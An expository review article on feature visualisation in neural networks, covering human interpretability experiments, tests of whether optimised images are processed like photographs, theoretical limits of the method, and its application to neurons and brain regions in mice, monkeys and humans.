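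Across the units from the 2023 study, these scores correlated with people's scores at 0.80. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82, because the human scores contain some random error. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. When 236 people took the test on these units, they did best on those rated easy and worst on those rated hard.

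The team then applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores. These results are mainly for photographs used as references, so they provide little evidence about optimised pictures.

The program only checks which test photograph looks more like which set of references, without identifying what activates the unit, yet this is enough to predict how well people do. People may often solve the task in the same way. If so, a high score shows that the references resemble the test photographs, but not that participants know which of the shared features activates the unit.

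### Passing the test by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that people can also beat chance when the references give them almost no information about what activates the unit. In trials from the 2023 study, they kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000.

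Sixty-two participants scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50, and 46 scored 53.6% on units from a vision transformer. Both results are significantly above chance (50%), which is what people should have scored if they needed to know what activates the unit.

This is possible because of the weakly activating photographs. If they show corn and one of the test photographs also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects. Some participants seem to have noticed this as early as the first study. Three of them told Borowski and colleagues afterwards that the weakly activating images had been important for their decisions.

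A score of 80% therefore does not mean that people understood the unit 30 points better than chance. The baseline also differs between networks, so small differences between their scores are unreliable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but when Colin and colleagues compare each score with its own baseline, the transformer leads by about 26 points to 23.

This reversal depends on how one corrects the scores. Suppose, as in the example with the covered photographs, that participants either learn the answer from the strongly activating images or fall back on elimination. They then learn it in (0.83 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 57.5%, of trials for ResNet-50 and in (0.80 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536), or about 57%, for the transformer. The two networks are practically equal on this measure, so the control is good evidence against ranking them by raw scores but weak evidence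 for the opposite ranking.

The control also affects how to interpret the first study's scores of 82% for optimised images and 92% for photographs, because participants there saw weakly activating images too. If elimination alone gave 60% in both conditions, the strongly activating images would add only 22 and 32 points, and photographs would still be 10 points ahead. But Colin and colleagues tested elimination only with photographs. It may be harder with weakly activating optimised pictures, which could explain part of the advantage of photographs.

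Elimination can't explain all of the photographs' advantage. The condition with a single strongly activating image had no weakly activating references, and photographs still led by 73% to about 65%. The control therefore casts more doubt on how well people understood the units than on whether photographs helped more.

### Is the test unfair to optimised pictures?

Borowski and colleagues discuss the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. They reply that such explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. They add that people often praise optimised pictures for showing precisely what a unit is sensitive to, and that this precision should have helped participants.

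The reply is convincing if the aim is to predict responses to photographs like those in the training set. It is less convincing if the aim is to find which feature causes the response, because the reference and test photographs share more than that feature. In the 2023 study, the strongly activating references came from the top of a unit's ranking and the strongly activating test photographs from just below. If the first 180 photographs show dogs with tennis balls, the next 20 probably do too. A participant can then use the dog to find the right answer even if the unit responds only to the ball, whereas a good optimised picture would leave out the dog.

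In the appendix to their 2023 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues describe a weakness of using photographs to show what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will be of birds, and will also contain beaks, claws and blue sky. A fairer test of optimised pictures would separate these features, for example by asking people whether a feather duster or a plucked chicken activates the unit more. People who had seen only the bird photographs would be unsure, but those who had seen a picture containing only feathers should be able to answer.

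The experiment with covered photographs comes closest to such a test, and in it photographs and optimised pictures did about equally well. This fits the idea that shared surroundings caused much of the photographs' lead in the original task. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, including the absence of weakly activating references.

Photographs may also help because people see them every day. Some participants in the first study found optimised pictures exhausting to interpret. In the test with covered photographs, people who had seen only optimised pictures also agreed relatively little about the answers. Practice might make optimised pictures easier to interpret, though the experts in the first study did no better than lay people.

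The pictures may also have been hard to use because of the units tested. The studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues mostly tested single channels, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes features correspond to individual units. If a channel responds to cats, foxes and cars, even accurate pictures of what it responds to may be confusing. But this would make both kinds of reference image less useful, so it does not by itself explain why photographs did better.

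A better method might produce more useful pictures. The user studies published with MACO and VITAL provide some evidence for this, but they compared optimised pictures only with each other, so they do not show that the new pictures would help people more than photographs do. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues accepted that a better way of explaining units might exist, but noted that they had used the two most common ones.

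### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. To avoid polysemantic units, they also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. The features came from six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained with class labels. The other four were foundation models, trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

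For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature was active. One group then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. Another group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

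The score for pointing depends on the heat map of the new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. Suppose the average activation is higher than that of 70% of the pixels, and a participant clicks on a spot whose activation is higher than that of 85%. The score is 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100.

The descriptions get two scores. For the first, CLIP measures how well the text matches small crops of the nine photographs around the spots where the feature was most active. Descriptions of other features average about 0.19. For the second, a language program measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

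| Network | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of four foundation models of similar size. Features that were active in a small, well-defined area tended to be easier to understand, which may explain part of the difference. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did much better at pointing than DINOv2.

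Classification accuracy was not significantly correlated with how understandable a network's features were, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the two are largely independent. Six networks are too few to establish this. The correlations between accuracy and the three main scores ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, which would be substantial if they were confirmed in a larger sample.

The new tasks have their own weaknesses. In the pointing task, people who don't understand a feature may still click on the most prominent object, which could often score above 50. Testing a group that saw only the new photograph would show how much this matters. The description task uses CLIP for scoring, and CLIP is also one of the networks in the comparison. This probably did not decide the main result, because the two networks trained on labels also came first with six other scoring models.

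### Feeling sure

DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings of the six networks but the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. People evidently thought they understood its features even when their descriptions differed.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar problem with optimised pictures. When participants used photographs as references, their confident answers were more often right than their hesitant ones for almost every network. With optimised pictures, this was true for two networks at most. A researcher who feels sure about a unit after looking only at its optimised pictures should therefore give that feeling little weight.

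Everyone in the study by Colin and colleagues saw the optimised MACO pictures together with photographs and heat maps, so the study cannot show whether the MACO pictures contributed to people's confidence or accuracy. The score of 86 for ViT-B could come entirely from the photographs and heat maps, or the MACO pictures might have helped with some features and misled people about others. To find out, researchers would have to test the same features with one group that doesn't see the MACO pictures and another that sees only those pictures.

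The 2021 experiment with covered photographs did include such separate groups. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected that mixing the two might combine the precision of optimised pictures with the familiarity of photographs, but people who saw both kinds did no better than those who saw only one. The experiment tested single channels of InceptionV1 with pictures made by the 2017 method, so the result may not apply to MACO pictures of sparse-autoencoder features.

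## Does a network process these pictures as it processes photographs?

People predict a unit's responses better from photographs than from optimised pictures, possibly because the two kinds of image activate the unit through different parts of the network. Suppose a photograph of a cat raises the "cat" score through units for ears, whiskers and paws, while an optimised picture raises the same score through other units. Studying the optimised picture would then reveal little about how the network recognises cats.

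In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether InceptionV1 processes optimised images differently from photographs. They suggest that such a difference may explain why photographs help people more.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

They tested class outputs because nobody disputes what these should detect. The output for "cat" should respond to cats, whereas a researcher can only guess what the picture for a channel should show. The team made pictures for class outputs with the 2017 method, ran them through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. They did the same with ImageNet photographs, leaving out any the network misclassified.

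To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations. The program ranks the activations in each image from highest to lowest and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between neuron i's two ranks and n is the number of neurons. (This form assumes that no two activations in an image are equal.) The result is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows invented activations for a layer with four neurons.

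| Image | Activations | Ranks | Correlation with photograph A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph A | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Cat photograph B | 30, 8, 9, 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.8 |
| Optimised picture | 5, 0, 40, 2 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 |

Photograph B activates the neurons more strongly than A, but this makes no difference because the order is almost the same.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because two cat photographs never match perfectly and photographs of different things still have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it for each layer:

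score = (v − d) / (s − d).

Here s is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, d is the average between photographs of different classes, and v is the average between a class's photographs and its optimised pictures. The score is 1 if the pictures resemble the class's photographs as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if the pictures resemble them only as much as photographs of other classes do. If s is 0.5, d is 0.3 and v is 0.32, the score is 0.1.

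The team counted 138 layers and sublayers in InceptionV1, and comparing all the photographs in all of them would have taken about 1,800 years. So they chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs.

The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. There, an optimised image of a cat produced activations about as similar to those for cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza would. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

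Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful optimised picture may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But researchers had described units well before the last layer as detectors for parts of objects, and a good optimised picture of a cat should activate the same detectors as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

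The rise in similarity in the last third of the network is weak evidence for the method. The search maximises a class score, so activations in the layers just before that score have to become more like those for real images of the class, whatever happened in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers can come from different paths through the network.

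### How much a low score proves

The conclusion is broader than the experiment, which tested ten class outputs of one network and one way of making pictures. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The experiment also left out the inner channels, which make up most of the 2017 catalogue. At least some pictures of inner channels are accurate, since the curve detectors in mixed3b responded to drawn curves much as their pictures suggested.

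A score might also be low partly because the method successfully isolates what an output responds to. An ideal picture for an output that responds only to feathers would leave out the beaks and sky in bird photographs, so it would score below 1. This can hardly explain scores close to 0, though, because units that respond to feathers should still make the picture more similar to bird photographs than to pizza photographs.

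The position of things in the image also affects the correlation. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions, so a cat's ear on the left of one image and on the right of another activates different neurons. This lowers the correlation between photographs as well, but photographs of a class often share a layout, with the object in the middle and the sky at the top, while optimised pictures often repeat eyes or snouts all over the image. Averaging each channel over its positions before the comparison would show how much of the low score comes from unusual layouts.

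A reviewer asked whether the pictures scored badly only because they are off-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the two reference values, s and d, with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most networks, and from NINCO, which contains only things outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs from the same class in either set were still much more similar to one another than ImageNet photographs were to optimised pictures. So either being off-distribution is not the cause, or optimised pictures are much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO's photographs are.

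This control compares unfamiliar photographs only with each other. A more relevant control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats, which look very different but are equally easy for people to recognise. If the drawings also scored near 0, a low score would not show that an image misrepresents its subject.

A high score can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a picture. They give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score well because it would activate the network much as those photographs do, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit score well automatically, since the test uses photographs as its standard.

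### Starting from a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new method should run the test on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites the chosen unit. The search maximises

f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

where x₀ is the photograph, h gives the activations of a layer, usually an early one, and τ applies the same random crop and noise to both images. The second term penalises the new image for activating that layer differently from the photograph.

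The test used Pearson correlation, averaged over the layers. Conventional visualisations again scored poorly. The accentuated photographs were more similar to real photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. The paper calls them "supernatural images".

This may mean that the accentuated images are more typical of their class, as we would expect from raising the class score, rather than unusually natural. Suppose a photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the whole class and a part of its own, and that the two are unrelated and vary equally. Two photographs of the same class then have a correlation of 0.5. If the method doubles the common part in one of them, the correlation rises to 2/√10, or about 0.63.

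The design also explains part of the good result, since the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps the image's early-layer activations close to those of the original. Starting from a photograph was not enough by itself, because without the penalty (λ = 0) the images drifted towards ordinary feature visualisations. With a very large λ, similarity was excellent in the early layers but worse in the later ones. A moderate value worked best overall.

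An image can mislead even if the network processes it like a photograph. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed considerably, although the iguana inhibited the school-bus output. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original. The method therefore also hides regions that contributed little to the unit's response. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that its penalty, like MACO's restriction, may rule out images that would reveal spurious features.

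Görgün and colleagues made a narrower comparison for VITAL, using the last layer of ResNet-50 before the class outputs. They placed photographs of five dog breeds on a flat map according to their activations, where each breed formed its own cluster. Pictures made with the 2017 coordinates were all in one spot away from the photographs. In InceptionV1, similarity to photographs had already risen by this depth, so the result seems to depend on the network or the settings.

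VITAL's pictures landed in the middle of the right clusters, but this was always likely because VITAL matches activations to those of real photographs. Pictures from DeepInversion, an older method that also uses activation statistics, fell into the right clusters too. This is more surprising, because Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them. An image's activations can therefore resemble those of photographs even when people struggle to recognise what the image shows.

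### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Better methods might bring the pictures closer to photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues also considered a perfect search, one that always found the images with the highest and lowest activation. They asked how well we could predict the unit's response to any other image if we had those two images and their activations.

Take a single input x between 0 and 1, such as the strength of a stripe pattern, and two units with these activations:

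f(x) = 0.04x + 1.92 max(0, x − 0.5)

g(x) = 1.96x − 1.92 max(0, x − 0.5)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

Both units respond more as the stripes get stronger, from their lowest activation at x = 0 to their highest at x = 1. Feature visualisation would therefore produce the same two images for each unit, one without stripes and one with the strongest possible stripes. But at x = 0.5, f is almost inactive and g is almost at its maximum. A prediction based only on these images would be the same for both units, so it must be wrong by at least 0.48 for one of them.

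Without studying the images, we could guess 0.5 for an activation known to lie between 0 and 1 and never be wrong by more than 0.5. According to the main theorem of Geirhos and colleagues, for certain broad classes of functions, no rule for interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. For any function in one of these classes and any rule, the same class contains another function with the same highest and lowest points whose value at some input differs from the rule's prediction by at least half the range.

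A second theorem is about the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing the extremes cannot guarantee a correct answer here either, as f and g show at x = 0.5.

| What we know about the function | Do the extremes guarantee good predictions? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network | No |
| It is a network with the lowest possible average error on some data | No |
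| It consists of straight pieces | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No |
| It has a known maximum steepness | Partly, if the maximum is low |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | Not in general |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The first theorem is weaker for convex functions, because it only rules out a guaranteed error below a quarter of the range. The example with stripes shows why a limit on slope helps. The steepest parts of f and g have a slope of 1.96, so a limit of 2 would exclude neither function. With a limit of 1, only the straight line from 0 to 1 would fit both end points, and we could predict every value exactly.

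With two inputs, knowing where a function is lowest and highest may not be enough to identify it, even if it is linear. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0). But at (1, 1), the first is 1 and the second is 0.

The result changes if we limit the length of the input vector instead of each value. The best input for the linear unit with weights 3 and 4 is then (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5. Multiplying that input by the activation gives the weights (3, 4). Geirhos and colleagues note that such a restriction could make linear functions predictable. It would not make InceptionV1 predictable, because its units beyond the first layer are not linear in the pixels.

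Geirhos and colleagues argue that their theorems extend to the photographs that activate a unit most. Two units can have the same top ten photographs and still respond differently to photographs very similar to those. The theory therefore gives no reason to replace optimised pictures with top photographs. But it supports sampling photographs from the whole range of activations, as researchers did for the curve detectors, because this shows how a unit responds between the extremes.

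### Are trained networks arbitrary functions?

The theorems show that a misleading counterpart exists for almost every function, but they don't show that training ever produces one. A unit in InceptionV1 was trained on photographs, and its behaviour between the extremes might be much more regular than the worst case the theorems allow.

This objection still applies to the row of the table that covers networks with the lowest possible average error, because the proof for that row allows any training data. To obtain a network that computes f, the proof assumes inputs spread evenly over the whole range, with labels whose average at each point is f. It constructs separate data for g in the same way. Photographs with ordinary class labels are a far more specific kind of data, and the theorem does not show that training on them can produce both functions.

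Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple and belong to large families of similar functions, so we have no reason to think that training could not produce them. The formulas for f and g support this, since each needs only one neuron that replaces negative values with zero. The two functions also differ by 0.48 on average over all values of x. Still, Geirhos and colleagues say it is an open problem how often training produces such functions.

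In experiments, people given optimised pictures made predictions that were better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a way of reading pictures that works for one unit would fail for its counterpart. That failure matters in practice only if real networks contain the counterpart. But accuracy with optimised pictures fell close to chance when the test photographs were less extreme. We would expect this if the extremes of real units, like those of f and g, are a poor guide to the values in between, although the drop does not prove that this was the cause.

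Geirhos and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction that units closer to linear should be easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started searches from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most and measured the angle the gradient turned between steps, which would be zero for a linear unit. Units whose gradients turned less at the very start of the search tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores.

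The correlation weakened when the measure included all 512 steps. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line between its start and end, showed no relationship. Geirhos and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. It suggests that the shape of a unit's function matters in trained networks too, but it doesn't show how often a picture is misleading.

The theory therefore shows that a picture is not guaranteed to be a good guide to a particular unit. Only further tests of that unit can establish whether it is.

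### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm what it does, and always to combine it with other methods. The work on curve detectors fits this advice because the researchers used other methods to test what the pictures suggested, but the 2015 conclusion about dumbbells and arms rested on the pictures alone.

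Erhan and colleagues, who invented the method, had said much the same in 2009. They wrote only that the pattern which activates a unit most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", and they doubted that simple representations of higher-layer units would still exist for larger images. *Feature Visualization* states that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and advises readers to check their predictions against dataset examples.

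But the same article claims that optimisation can reveal "what a model is really looking for". The low scores in InceptionV1 count against this stronger claim, at least for class outputs. A picture can show something that raises a class score without showing what raises that score in photographs, and the article gives no test for telling these cases apart. The layer-by-layer comparison is a first attempt at such a test.

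The limits are more serious when the person examining a model did not build it. Geirhos and colleagues show that whoever builds a model can make its visualisations misleading. The pictures are therefore not enough to audit a model on their own, even if they become part of the testbeds for AI applications, as Nguyen and colleagues proposed in their 2019 survey.

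## Does the method work on brains and on language models?

A program that optimises an image for a unit in InceptionV1 can calculate the unit's activation at every step, so nobody needs to check that the finished image excites it. For a neuron in a brain, the image is only a prediction of what will excite the neuron, and an experiment can prove it wrong.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the usual procedure, which has four steps:

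1. Researchers show an animal many photographs and record how strongly its neurons respond to each.
2. They train a network to predict these responses from the photographs.
3. They optimise an image for the network's copy of one neuron.
4. They show the image to the animal and measure the real neuron's response.

The last step could easily fail. If f(x) is the neuron's real response to the image x and e(x) is the model's error, the model predicts f(x) + e(x). The search maximises this sum, so a large error raises an image's score as much as a large real response does. For example, one image might have a real response of 10 and no error, while another has a real response of 4 and an error of 8. The search selects the second because the model predicts 12, but the animal's neuron responds at only 4. Faint patterns like those in adversarial examples could produce such errors.

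*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that brain models trained on natural videos predict responses to similar videos well, but predict responses to artificial stimuli poorly. So when an optimised image has the predicted effect on a real neuron, the model must have captured something that holds beyond the photographs used to fit it.

### Corners and checkerboards in the mouse

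Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) tested the procedure, which they called an inception loop, on V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in five mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 different photographs for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons. They used another 100 photographs, each shown ten times, to test the model and measure how consistently the neurons responded.

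Overnight, the researchers trained a network with three convolutional layers, which all the neurons shared, and a separate set of output weights for each neuron. The network also accounted for where the mouse was looking, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running. Its predictions reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the variability of the recordings allowed. For 150 neurons per mouse, the researchers ran regularised gradient ascent from random images.

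Many of the optimised images had sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. They looked quite different from the image that textbooks say V1 neurons, as edge detectors, respond to best. That image is a Gabor pattern, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out at its border. Over the following days, the researchers showed the mice the optimised images along with several alternatives and compared the responses of the same neurons.

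| Optimised image compared with | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the optimised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image of a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch from 5,000 new photographs | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The whole photograph around that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patterns is the most interesting because it contradicts an established view, using images no one had thought to try. The optimised images had a smaller advantage over photographs, and for most individual neurons it was not statistically significant. The best photographic patches also closely resembled the optimised images, so the unusual shapes occur in nature and are not merely products of the search. They are rare, though. The model predicts that only 0.04% of the photographs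 would excite a typical neuron more than three quarters as strongly as its optimised image.

Walker and colleagues chose the 150 neurons in each mouse from those that responded reliably and that both the network and the linear model predicted reasonably well. The method might do worse on other neurons.

They also found that an optimised image is a poor template for predicting a neuron's responses to other images. Using an image as a template means multiplying each of its pixels by the corresponding pixel of a new image and adding up the results. The linear model's patterns predicted those responses better than the optimised images did, although they excited the neurons less. The image that excites a neuron most can therefore differ from the pattern that best summarises its behaviour, as one would expect from the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues.

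### Pushing neurons past their natural range

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) applied the approach to monkeys in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*. They used a network's internal activations to predict activity in V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway. Their optimised images drove activity at the chosen sites in V4 above the levels that natural images produced.

Bashivan and colleagues also tried to control whole populations of sites independently, which is a harder test of the model. Suppose two neighbouring sites both respond to curves, but only one also responds to red. A red curve excites both. To excite only the site that responds to red, the search has to find a different image, perhaps a red patch without a curve, and the model has to predict the responses of both sites correctly. The researchers call their control "not yet perfect" but better than anything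 before it.

Such control may prove more useful to neuroscientists than the pictures. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* suggests holding the activity of one brain region at a chosen level and observing the effect on another. The images used for this must reliably produce the chosen activity, but people don't need to be able to say what they show.

### Letting the neuron run the search

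In a third 2019 study, *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late visual area where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or places. They used no model of the neurons and could not compute a gradient through a real brain, so they used a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like the one that produced the fooling images.

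The images came from a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, the same one that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had used on CaffeNet. The search began with 40 grey textures. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and the algorithm ranked the codes by how many spikes, or electrical pulses, the neuron fired. It kept the ten best codes and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly changing codes that had done well. The search lasted one to three hours and up to 250 rounds, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the screen.

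Every score came from the real neuron, so the search could not exploit a model's errors. An image could still score high by chance, because a neuron's response to the same image varies. But the ten best images stayed in the next round, where any that had scored high by chance would probably score lower.

In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, responses to the generated images rose significantly. The researchers also compared the strongest response to any generated image with the strongest response to the natural images they showed during the search. The two differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the generated image drew the stronger response in 24 of these. In the other 21, the difference could have been due to chance, so the search found very effective images, but often they were not clearly more effective than the best natural image.

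For one neuron, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded most strongly to monkeys' faces and torsos. Another site was among the few that responded more strongly to natural images than to generated ones. It responded slightly more strongly to photographs of an animal carer in a protective mask and gown, who visited the monkeys every day. The image generated for this site somewhat resembled the carer.

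Ponce and colleagues then checked whether the pictures help predict responses to new photographs. They used activations in a late layer of AlexNet to find photographs that were similar to a neuron's picture, moderately similar or very different. The neurons tended to respond most to the similar photographs. This result is more useful than a high response to the picture itself, because it concerns images that a monkey might see. But they compared photographs at the extremes of similarity, which should be easier than predicting the order of several moderately similar ones.

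The same method, XDREAM, often found images that excited a unit of the network CaffeNet more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) later tested the method more systematically on network units, because the tests needed more trials than would be practical with living neurons.

### One neuron, two pictures

A high response shows that a picture excites the neuron, but not which part of the picture matters or what the neuron is for. If a neuron responds to a certain curved edge, for example, a generator that has learned to draw birds may draw that edge as part of a bird's neck, and a researcher may then call the neuron a bird detector.

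Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, observed almost exactly this. They used the responses at each recording site to guide two searches at once, one with the generator from 2019, which tends to produce textures and loose shapes, and the other with BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the first search ended with a brown curved surface and the second with a bird-like creature on grass. Both pictures excited the site about equally.

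The experiment covered 154 sessions with two monkeys. The table shows how many searches significantly raised a site's activity.

| Area | Sessions | Successful with the texture generator | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 106 | 67 | 65 |

A researcher using only BigGAN would have found no good image for any site in V1, and could have concluded that these neurons are hard to excite. In the inferotemporal cortex, the two generators worked equally often but usually produced different-looking images, so each site's apparent preference depended on the generator.

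Wang and Ponce think the two pictures for a site share small local features, such as the curved edge. To test this, they estimated which areas of each picture best explained the site's responses. For pairs of pictures from the same site, these areas had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for pairs from different sites. Overall similarity, as measured by a network, was 0.414 for pictures from the same site and 0.397 for pictures from different sites. Both differences are statistically significant but small. They show that something about the site carries over from one generator to the other, but they don't rule out superposition, in which some sites respond to several unrelated things. Wang and Ponce accept that this may also play a part.

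They also examined whether a search had reached a peak. Starting from the final BigGAN image, they changed its code in small steps along 10 to 20 directions and recorded the responses. The response should fall on both sides if the image is at a peak, but keep rising on one side if the search stopped partway up a slope. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that affected the response showed a peak and 12% showed a steady slope. After unsuccessful ones, the figures were 25% and 36%. Even a successful search therefore sometimes stops at an image that could be changed to raise the response further.

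A neuron can also have many equally good images. Walker and colleagues had found that searches from different random starts led to much the same image. They took this as a sign that the neurons they chose had few obvious invariances, which are changes to an image that leave the response the same. In 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* described a search for such changes in the same area, which produced images that differed from a neuron's most exciting image but still excited it strongly. Control images made by changing the most exciting image in random directions drew only 55% as much response, although they were closer to it pixel by pixel. A single optimised image cannot show that the neurons tolerated some large changes but not other, smaller ones.

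The most exciting image also doesn't show what suppresses a neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used models of neurons in monkey V1 and V4 to optimise images for the lowest predicted response as well as the highest. It concentrated on neurons that respond to most images to some degree. A weak response from such a neuron can be as informative as a strong one. For example, if its activity ranges from 2 to 10 and a typical photograph produces 6, a researcher learns as much from a photograph that lowers it to 2 as from one that raises it to 10.

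### Images for regions of the human brain

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan that measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains very many neurons, so an image optimised for a voxel shows what excites its neurons on average. If half of them respond to eyes and half to mouths, the best image will probably show both, even though no single neuron responds to both.

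In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) took about 78,000 activations from across Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, for every frame of a set of film clips. For each voxel, they fitted a weighted sum of these activations to the fMRI responses of people who had watched the clips, so that the voxel works like an extra output unit of the network. They then optimised images for these units, using random transformations and the wave coordinates from *Feature Visualization*.

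The pictures agreed with what neuroscientists already knew. Voxels in an early visual area produced patches of high contrast in the expected part of the image, while voxels in face regions produced eyes and mouths. This is encouraging, but judging images by eye has misled people about network units, so the researchers made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, each person responded more to the images made for that region than to those made for the others. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other.

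They then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three regions, including the ones for faces and for bodies, responded significantly more to the images made for them. The images therefore reflect something that different people's brains share. However, these tests compared optimised images only with one another. They show that the face region responds more to an image made for it than to one made for the scene region, but not that it responds more to that image than to a photograph of a face.

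Shinkle and Lescroart also found voxels outside the known body regions whose images resembled upright bodies. They present this as a lead that needs its own experiment, which seems right.

In other recent work, the images remain predictions. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate 200 images for each of several groups of brain regions and displayed the five with the highest predicted response. These images depicted the categories that earlier studies had linked to the regions. But the same brain model guided the generator and picked the five images, so an error in the model would affect both steps. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* combined a generator with an evolutionary search to optimise images for a model of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion,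 and for models of its subregions.

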